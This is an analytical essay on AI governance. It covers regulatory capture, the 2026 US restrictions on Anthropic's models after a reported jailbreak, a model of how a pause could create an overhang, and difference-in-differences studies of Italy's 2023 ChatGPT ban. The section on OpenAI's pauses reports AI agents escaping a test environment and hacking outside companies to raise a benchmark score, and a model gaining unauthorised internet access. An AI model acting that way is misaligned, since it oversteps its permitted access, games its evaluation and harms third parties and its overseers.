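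Tabarrok's main precedent is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970 and requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. According to Tabarrok, oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so a law that environmentalists fought for now obstructs clean energy. Reviews are slow and expensive, so an industry with enough influence to win an exemption gains an advantage over one that has to go through them. Many AI safety proposals would similarly have officials approve models, which could give well-connected developers the same advantage.

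*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* also cites NEPA's exemptions and uses short stories to show how an AI regulator might go wrong. In one, a small team asks for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work. The regulator refuses, but approves huge requests from leading developers and defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms. In another, a safety researcher stops investigating a model's possibly dangerous abilities because the law requires them to fix a minor fault in face recognition. The stories make the mechanism easy to understand, but they are fiction and can't show how often it occurs.

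One of Tabarrok's readers, tlevin, objected to the choice of precedent. tlevin accepted that some regulations backfire, but argued that to predict AI rules will, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA are more relevant or more numerous than successes. tlevin's examples of successes were the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Clean Air Act is particularly awkward for Tabarrok's argument because it came from the same environmental movement as NEPA and passed in the same year.

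People who choose precedents after seeing how they turned out can reach whatever conclusion they like. It is fairer to choose past laws that resemble the proposal in design, and only then look at their results. The bans on CFCs and leaded petrol covered substances that inspectors could measure, whereas NEPA sets out a procedure and leaves a lot to officials' judgment. A licensing scheme for AI models is more like NEPA, while disclosure laws such as SB 53 are closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. Tabarrok's warning therefore applies more to licensing than to disclosure.

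Even the verdict on NEPA is incomplete. Congress did not pass the law to cut carbon emissions, and a full assessment would have to count the damaging projects it stopped or improved as well as the clean ones it delayed.

Another reader, Mjreard, argued that other groups will lobby for AI rules whatever safety advocates do, so the alternative to a carefully designed rule may be a worse rule rather than no rule. Mjreard gave the example of Germany in the early 2000s, where supporters of solar research could improve a flawed energy policy without backing its restrictions on nuclear power. David Mathers added that a government can leave AI companies unregulated and still spend heavily on military AI. If it would have spent the money anyway, military AI is not a harm caused by regulating the companies.

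### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve companies instead of the public. An established company may welcome an expensive rule if its rivals find it harder to afford. For example, a compulsory $5 million test would cost 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but half for one with $10 million.

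The last story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives an extreme example of this. Lawmakers require a licence to train any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. This effectively outlaws the useful open-source models, which anyone could download and modify. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few large developers. Those developers' profits double, and they end up dictating policy to the government.

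David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

A company's support for a rule that benefits it is weak evidence of capture, because a rule can be good for both the company and the public. A rise in market concentration is not enough evidence either. The testing rule in the first section's invented example concentrated the market whether or not anyone intended it to. Drafts and lobbying records would be stronger evidence if they showed that a company had obtained wording that burdens its rivals without making anyone safer.

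Lawmakers can reduce the risk by applying a law only to large developers, as California and New York did. Arbel observes that the technology lobby resists even light rules, which would be odd if regulation mainly protected established companies. But a developer may support a rule that the rest of its industry opposes, or one that leaves safety work to its customers. If safety advocates stay out of the debate for fear of capture, these developers will still lobby and will face less opposition.

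### Backlash

Warnings about AI can also lead to action that the people who gave them didn't want. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok uses the exchange to argue that politicians can turn fear of AI into support for whatever they already wanted to do.

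Advocates can also make enemies. In September 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism". A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described lawmakers' growing impatience with AI leaders in general.

Hostility of this kind counts against a campaign, but the campaign may also win influential allies. Mathers replied to Tabarrok that President Biden's commerce secretary had chosen Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, for a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. An evaluator has to count both the hostility and the allies, and the hostility may get more news coverage than an appointment like Christiano's.

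### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

The US government's June 2026 order restricting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models shows how hard it is to prove that advocacy has backfired. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. According to Kahn, it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

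In early June, Trump signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government security checks before release. The restrictions came ten days later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). That week, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of its Mythos 5 model. The company had kept Mythos 5 from most users because of its hacking abilities.

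According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

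Amazon may have prompted the order. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was one of several technology leaders who had raised security concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). In *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jassy told officials researchers had used Fable to obtain information for cyberattacks.

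The restrictions lasted 18 days. The government lifted them on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards (Crilly, 2026, *Security expert*).

Some critics said that Anthropic had brought this on itself. It had called Mythos too dangerous to release broadly, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Jon Decker, in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), also faulted the company for lobbying for regulation, including export controls on chips. He cited an unnamed official who thought it naive to tell everyone that a product might destroy the world and expect the government to stay out.

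The critics are right only if a quieter Anthropic, with the same models, jailbreak and Pentagon dispute, would have been much less likely to receive the order. Some experts, however, saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The timing suggests that the jailbreak was the immediate trigger, because Anthropic's warnings about Mythos had begun earlier and the order came within days of Jassy's complaint. The warnings could still have made officials more willing to believe his complaint.

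Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't settle why the government restricted Anthropic. If Anthropic is right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, the lack of restrictions on GPT-5.5 suggests that something besides ability was involved, possibly Anthropic's warnings, its dispute with the Pentagon or the complaint from Amazon. Decker writes that the government later imposed similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials may have been reacting to what the models could do, or Anthropic's warnings may have changed how they saw the whole industry.

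Internal government records would be better evidence, especially if they showed officials relying on Anthropic's own statements to justify the order. Even then, the warnings might have made only a small difference. Suppose a company in Anthropic's position had a 30% chance of receiving such an order if it kept quiet and a 40% chance if it issued warnings. About three-quarters of the orders given to companies that issued warnings would then have happened anyway.

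Whether the advocacy backfired also depends on its aim. The order clearly hurt Anthropic's business. The company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but this order blocked its models without such a process. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome the order, as Ball suggested. Anyone judging the advocacy as a whole would have to count its successes too, such as any part it played in passing the state disclosure laws.

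In issuing the order, officials used an old power for a new purpose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Those controls existed long before anyone campaigned for AI safety laws, so opposing such laws would not have prevented the order. A law setting out when the government may block a model, and what evidence it must show, might have made the order easier to challenge. But unless that law also limited export controls, officials could still have used them instead of the new procedure.

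## Whether slowing AI development lowers risk or postpones it

Lawmakers use safety standards and disclosure rules to change how companies develop AI. Supporters of a pause or slowdown want to delay more powerful AI so that everyone has longer to prepare for it. Their opponents think a delay would only postpone the danger, and perhaps make it worse.

A pause lowers risk only if it slows the world's most advanced AI development, not just development in one company or country. People also have to use the extra time for work that makes AI safer, such as studying how models go wrong, protecting them from theft or passing better laws. The benefit also has to last after the pause ends.

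Each of these steps can fail in a harmful way. Research may move to less careful developers, or a careful developer may lose its lead to a careless one. Safety researchers may be unable to learn much more without stronger models. Unused computing power may build up, creating an "overhang" that allows a rapid jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. The pause may also end at a bad time, such as during a military crisis, when governments are rushing to make up lost ground.

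### A simple model of overhang

Suppose we measure AI progress in years, where one year means the progress developers would normally make in a year. During a pause of T years, they miss T years of progress. If they quickly recover a share c of it afterwards, they stay behind the old trend by:

lasting delay = T(1 − c)

If c is 0, progress resumes at its old speed and everything arrives T years late. If c is 1, developers catch up completely and there is no lasting delay. The table shows two values in between, for a two-year pause followed by six months of catching up:

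| | c = 0.25 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed progress recovered | 6 months | 21.6 months |
| Lasting delay | 18 months | 2.4 months |
| Speed of progress while catching up | 2 times normal | 4.6 times normal |
| Time taken to make six months' normal progress | 3 months | under 6 weeks |

The last row matters for safety because researchers want to study models that are close to a dangerous ability before anyone builds one that has it. If c is 0.9, a study period that would normally last six months shrinks to less than six weeks.

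To weigh the delay against the faster change, suppose each year of lasting delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by b percentage points, and each year of progress that developers recover in a rush raises it by h points. Then:

reduction in risk = bT(1 − c) − hcT

The pause backfires if c is greater than b/(b + h). For example, if b and h are both 1, it backfires when developers recover more than half of the missed progress. With those values, the two-year pause would lower the risk by 1 point if c is 0.25 and raise it by 1.6 points if c is 0.9. A longer pause makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. Nobody has measured b or h, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which quantities people must disagree about if they disagree about whether the pause helps.

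The timing of a pause also matters in this model. The lasting delay applies to abilities that developers reach after they have finished catching up, but a pause delays nearer ones by more. Even if c is 0.9, an ability that is one year away at normal speed would arrive after about 2.2 years, a delay of 14 or 15 months. A pause shortly before a dangerous threshold can therefore provide useful time even if developers later make up most of the lost progress.

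### What determines how much progress developers recover

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, partly because she expected a large overhang. The computing power that a given sum could buy had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause, and developers could use the full increase as soon as the pause ended.

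Better chips alone would recover less of the missed progress than this suggests. According to the figures from Kolt and colleagues in the first section, the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year, or at least two doublings. Better value for money from chips accounts for only 0.4 doublings a year. If only chips kept improving, developers returning with their old budgets could recover about a fifth of the missed growth in computing power.

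The share would be higher if companies kept building data centres to serve existing customers, or if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. A ban only on large training runs would allow both. Lifting the limits gradually would make the jump smaller, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage this carefully.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives reasons to expect AI to make up less of the delayed progress after a pause. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, so a pause would probably slow chip development too. Investors might move their money elsewhere, and students might choose other careers. The money could return quickly after the pause, but replacing the people would take longer.

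The same research group searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for signs of overhang, meaning cases where an outside event stopped progress in a technology while its main inputs kept improving, and rapid growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause.

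Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the cause of the pause was technical. Engineers had to make three design changes at once before they could improve the cables further. In a LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the US navy between the world wars came up as another possible case, but the navies of the other great powers didn't follow the same pattern.

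AI Impacts concludes that catch-up growth is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed after a pause. This is some evidence against a large c, but the search included far fewer real tests than graphs, because outside events rarely stop a technology and then cease to constrain it entirely. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that many technologies advance through research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

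Governments may never completely lift restrictions on AI development. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposed it will probably be weaker. When scientists ended a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Lasting restrictions would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities less likely, but they could also delay the benefits of AI for much longer than the ban's supporters intended.

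### Belrose's case in 2023, and what has changed

Belrose thought a pause would not only create an overhang but also harm safety research, because researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already, meaning it mostly did what its developers intended. Before 2020, researchers had no powerful language models to study, and she thought their mostly theoretical work had achieved little.

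Belrose also expected research to move to countries outside the agreement, and to illegal laboratories inside it. She thought the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most likely to leave. If every country did join, she feared that the powers needed to enforce the pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

Supporters of a pause reply that very few people have worked on the theory of AI safety, so the earlier record doesn't show how much a serious effort could achieve. If researchers turned out to need stronger models, governments could end the pause and let AI advance slowly. Some prefer a slowdown from the start. Under one proposal, developers would take five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025. They would use better chips as those became available, so there would be less of an overhang and no single date on which to lift the limits.

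Belrose's argument about weak models was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

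Belrose also assumed that AI would advance gradually if there were no pause, and thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe came from sudden jumps. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. This recursive self-improvement weakens Belrose's argument, because a jump may now come even without a pause. But it could also make an overhang more dangerous, since AI researchers might catch up after a pause much faster than human researchers could.

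Her concern about research moving elsewhere doesn't depend on how strong the models are, and it became the main issue in a later debate.

### Is a second-best pause worse than none?

In 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that even people who care only about preventing catastrophes should oppose a pause. Leicht thought AI was developing under fairly good conditions, with little unused computing power, several companies competing, and democracies controlling the supply of advanced chips. He argued that a pause would put those conditions at risk.

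Leicht expected that if politicians enacted a pause, it would be "second best": it would apply to one country and leave out export controls and limits on companies' internal use of AI. It could pass because many people dislike AI for ordinary reasons, such as its effect on jobs, and a national pause would satisfy them. Safety advocates might have enough influence to make a pause popular but not enough to get the international agreement they wanted.

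A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that a pause is meant to gain time, not to start again and hope for better conditions. The critic considered competition between several companies dangerous because it makes them race, and argued that removing humans from AI research would speed up progress much more than any overhang would. The critic expected the US national security establishment to oppose a one-country pause and the president to either veto it or negotiate an international one.

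Leicht called this an unreliable prediction. For it to come true, the security establishment would have to be able to delay a popular law for months or years but lack the power or interest to stop it. Leicht also thought a pause would damage the AI industry's finances. Companies would put some of their chips to other uses, while governments and other developers looked for new ways to build advanced AI, perhaps ones the pause did not cover.

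This last argument is in tension with the fear of a large overhang. If investors leave and companies use their chips for something else, developers will have less unused capacity when the pause ends, so c will be smaller. Either harm is possible, but an opponent of a pause can't assume both at full size.

Both sides were partly guessing about a law that nobody had written. Another participant pointed to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a moratorium on new data centres and ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. The export ban makes the bill less one-sided than the pause Leicht feared, although Congress could remove the ban before passing the rest.

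### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

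The letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had already said in June that it would support a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on a shared framework for pacing AI development.

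Amodei's September plan called for independent evaluators inside each company, limits on the speed of progress agreed among democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination, but not for a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the US lead over China, which chip controls help to protect, is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

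In the November essay, Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the company might lengthen the period later.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. For a rough estimate, suppose the speed is exactly double and the waiting period removes all of that help. Developers would then make half as much progress during the wait, so a 14-day wait would delay them by seven days and a 90-day wait would delay them by 45. The real delay would be smaller, because older models could still help.

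The waiting period would do more to limit runaway progress, in which AI builds its successors very quickly, than to slow today's research. If each generation had to wait before helping to build the next, a company could complete at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a company's three-month lead if its rivals kept up their speed.

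Some critics doubt that the companies are serious. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though responding favourably is much easier than delaying a model. Karpf objects that companies should not decide how to regulate themselves, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

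Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence about what it does with the time.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Altman said it had forced the company to pause training.

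On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

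A month later OpenAI stopped again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

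By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had started training its most advanced models without live internet access and could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain kinds of advanced training.

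These episodes show that a leading developer can pause briefly and resume, even in a competitive market. The specific work done during them also answers Amodei's question about 2023, "what would you do with the extra time?" For example, Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay.

This evidence doesn't show how much the pauses reduced risk. OpenAI might have introduced the same safeguards without pausing, only more slowly, and a count of fixed issues doesn't show how serious they were. The September incident suggests that the August measures were not enough, although closer monitoring could also have revealed more problems. To estimate the net effect, an evaluator would need to know how often models would have escaped without the pauses and what rival developers did during them.

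An 11-day pause also provides almost no evidence about overhang. Even if OpenAI never made up the missed progress, it would be only 11 days behind, which is too short a delay to distinguish from ordinary variation between model releases. If the pause made AI safer, it was mainly because OpenAI added safeguards before restarting. A two-year national pause would affect investment, careers and foreign competitors in ways that an 11-day stop at one company would not.

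### What the two sides would need to find out

One factual disagreement is how much of the lost progress developers would recover after a pause. Researchers could narrow it by estimating how much better chips, larger budgets and better training methods each contributed to recent progress, and which of these would continue under a particular pause. If a longer interruption ever occurs, they could check whether models return to the earlier trend or stay behind it.

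People also disagree about how much safety research can achieve with existing models. Researchers can test this without a pause by applying methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next. If the methods usually keep working, extra time with today's models is valuable; if not, Belrose's objection still has force.

The risk from research moving elsewhere depends on who would continue it and how careful they are. During OpenAI's pauses, for example, evaluators could have checked whether rivals hired its staff, gained its customers or brought forward their own training. To judge how careful each developer was, they would also have needed comparable records of safety incidents. A rival that learns from the leader's published models might slow down when the leader does.

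Judging a pause also requires predicting how much AI will speed up AI research. If AI will soon speed up its own development several times over, a delay before then could be worth much more than the same delay later. METR's finding supports this concern, but a doubling of speed is still far from AI that improves itself without people. Repeated measurements would show whether the effect is growing.

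The hardest disagreement to settle is about how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Suppose an imperfect pause removes a tenth of the existing risk of catastrophe but adds one percentage point by moving research to less careful developers. Someone who puts the existing risk at 2% will conclude that the pause raises it to 2.8%, while someone who puts it at 50% will conclude that the pause lowers it to 46%. They can reach these opposite conclusions even if they agree on everything else about the pause, including how much research would move abroad.

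## Measuring a policy's effect with natural experiments

Many disagreements about an AI policy are about what would have happened without it. Medical researchers estimate what would have happened without a drug by choosing at random who gets it, then comparing those people with the ones who don't. Governments rarely assign laws at random, but a law sometimes applies to one group and not to a similar one, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Economists call this a natural experiment.

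Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is an example of a natural experiment. For nine hours on 20 March, a fault exposed the chat histories and payment details of some subscribers, including 440 users in Italy, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025). On 30 March the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and the next day OpenAI cut off access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

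*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ban came without warning, and that the regulator acted to protect privacy, not in response to anything in the economy. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could use them for comparison. The resulting studies cover ChatGPT as it was in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much harm a ban on current AI tools would do. They are more useful as examples of the method and of how researchers can study the same event and reach opposite results.

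### Difference-in-differences

Suppose we want to know how the ban affected programmers, and we have the average number of code changes each programmer made per week. These numbers are invented:

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 6.0 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| France | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |

Looking only at Italy, the ban seems to have cost 0.3 changes a week, but other things may have changed in April too. Looking only at the ban period, Italians made 0.4 more changes than the French, but they also made more before the ban. Difference-in-differences avoids both problems by subtracting the change in France from the change in Italy:

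effect = (5.7 − 6.0) − (5.3 − 5.0) = −0.6

The French increase serves as an estimate of what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Italian programmers' output would have risen from 6.0 to 6.3, so the ban reduced it by 0.6, or almost 10%.

This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The groups don't have to start at the same level. If French output rose because of something that happened only in France, Italy would have stayed at 6.0 without the ban, and the true effect would be −0.3, half the estimate. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what Italian output would have been in April 2023 without the ban.

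With records for many people over many days, researchers usually get the estimate from an equation:

outcome for person i on day t = αᵢ + λₜ + β · Dᵢₜ + error

αᵢ is the person's usual level, and λₜ is whatever affected everyone on that day. D equals 1 for people in Italy during the ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ban.

### What researchers found in Italy

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website that programmers use to store and share code and that records every public action. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released less than three weeks after the ban began, reported that Italian programmers' output had fallen by around 50% for two business days. The paper used data on 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France.

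The 50% refers only to the fall in the chance that a user published a "release" (a finished version of a program for others to download) on a given day. That chance was about 2.4%, and the ban appeared to lower it by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for other users.

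The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of roughly a tenth to a fall of nine-tenths. For those two days the researchers tested four measures in two groups of users, making eight tests in total. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

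A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It compared 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. Overall, there was no clear change in the chance that a user produced something on a given day. For less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance rose by about 8% over the four days and about 10% over the first two. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they struggled to correct. The rise in their chance of producing something was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, but a rise in the share of code changes that project owners accepted still was.

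Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and matched Italians with similar users elsewhere. Italians' output of new projects, code changes and requests to merge code fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users.

Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices instead. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones in the rest of the EU and the UK, and identified the industries where ChatGPT could do the most work, such as information and professional services. Shares in Italian companies in these industries did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. The researchers also compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company could not explain any difference between the two groups.

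A later article by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy, Germany and France and concluded that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop computers.

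| Study | Sample | Outcome | Window | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | 8,193 GitHub users | Chance of publishing a release on a given day | 2 business days before, 2 after | About −50% for users with an organisation; no clear effect for others |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | 36,358 GitHub users | Chance of any output on a given day | 4 working days before, 4 after | No clear effect overall; about +8% for less experienced users |
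| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | Amount of output per week | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for the newest users |
| Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) | 456 listed companies | Share returns | 31 March to 28 April | About −9% for exposed Italian companies |
| Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) | 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies | Chance of a forecast in a given month | January to March, then the ban | −10.9% for analysts in Italy |

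### Checking the comparison

Before trusting such an estimate, researchers usually check whether the two groups followed the same trend before the policy. Bonabi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the weeks they tested before the ban. But relative to the other countries, Italian output was about 6% higher in the two earliest weeks than in the week just before the ban, a difference close to the effect they report. Based on the weekly figures, the fall seems to be about 4% instead of 6.4% if we compare the ban with only the previous four weeks.

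Another of their results is a warning sign that something besides access to ChatGPT may have changed in Italy relative to France and Portugal. Italians' reviews and discussions of other people's code did not clearly change during the ban, but after it ended they were 9.6% above their level before it. Bonabi and colleagues count this increase as a benefit of ChatGPT, but Italians had access both before and after the ban, so access alone can't explain it.

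Researchers can also pretend that the policy began on a date when nothing happened. If they still find an effect, the method is picking up something other than the policy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) tested a false start date one week before Italy's ChatGPT ban, and most of the effects they found were close to zero. However, the acceptance rate for code changes by less experienced Italians appeared to fall by 0.6 percentage points in this test, then rose by 1.2 points after the real ban, so part of that rise may have been a return to normal.

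The same idea works with outcomes that the policy should not affect. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked at GitHub activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found no change. Bertomeu and colleagues looked at earlier bad news about Italy, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country's debt in August 2022. AI-exposed companies did not do especially badly then, so they are probably not just more sensitive to bad news about Italy.

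Another check is to change the comparison group. In the 2024 study, Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped Austria, France and Spain in turn, and the results stayed similar. This makes it less likely that an event in one of those countries produced the result, but it can't rule out an event in Italy. Every study of the ban has this weakness. The GitHub researchers had tens of thousands of users but only one country with a ban, and their margins of error don't account for other events that affected all Italians at once, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published margins.

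### Why the results differ

The two papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky are compatible, because programmers can publish fewer finished versions while doing as much work as before. The fall in finished versions in the 2023 paper was also concentrated among users with older accounts, so it doesn't contradict the later paper's finding about users with newer accounts.

The disagreement with Bonabi and colleagues is harder to explain. They suggest that four days is too short to see the effect on software projects, which take weeks, but they found an even larger fall, 8.7%, in the first week of the ban alone. They also measured how much people produced, not just whether they produced anything. But Kreitmeir and Raschky tried measures of quantity too, and less experienced users' output still rose.

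Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 study and *Beyond Code* still differ in several ways. Less experienced users in the 2024 study include people with six-year-old accounts, while the novices in *Beyond Code* are the newest quarter of users. France is the only comparison country the studies share. The first week in *Beyond Code* includes a weekend and Good Friday, days that Kreitmeir and Raschky left out. The statistical models also treat very active users differently, which may matter because a small number of people write much of the code.

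Even the overall result in the 2024 study depends on whether the analysis lets output in Italy and the other countries follow different straight-line trends. The main analysis does. Without separate trends, overall Italian output rose by a statistically significant 5%. Running both teams' analyses on the same users and days would show which choices reverse the sign. Until someone does that, the GitHub studies don't settle whether the ban helped or hurt inexperienced programmers.

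Share prices measure investors' expectations about future profits. Exposed Italian shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been worrying more about future regulation than about four weeks of lost work. The 9% is the difference between two gaps. The estimates imply that exposed Italian companies did about 4 percentage points worse than other Italian companies, while exposed companies elsewhere did nearly 5 points better than other companies there. More than half of the 9% therefore comes from exposed companies outside Italy doing well.

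The share price study also found larger losses for young and small companies. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had been helping them compete with established rivals, in which case the ban protected those rivals.

### Synthetic control, and how people got around the ban

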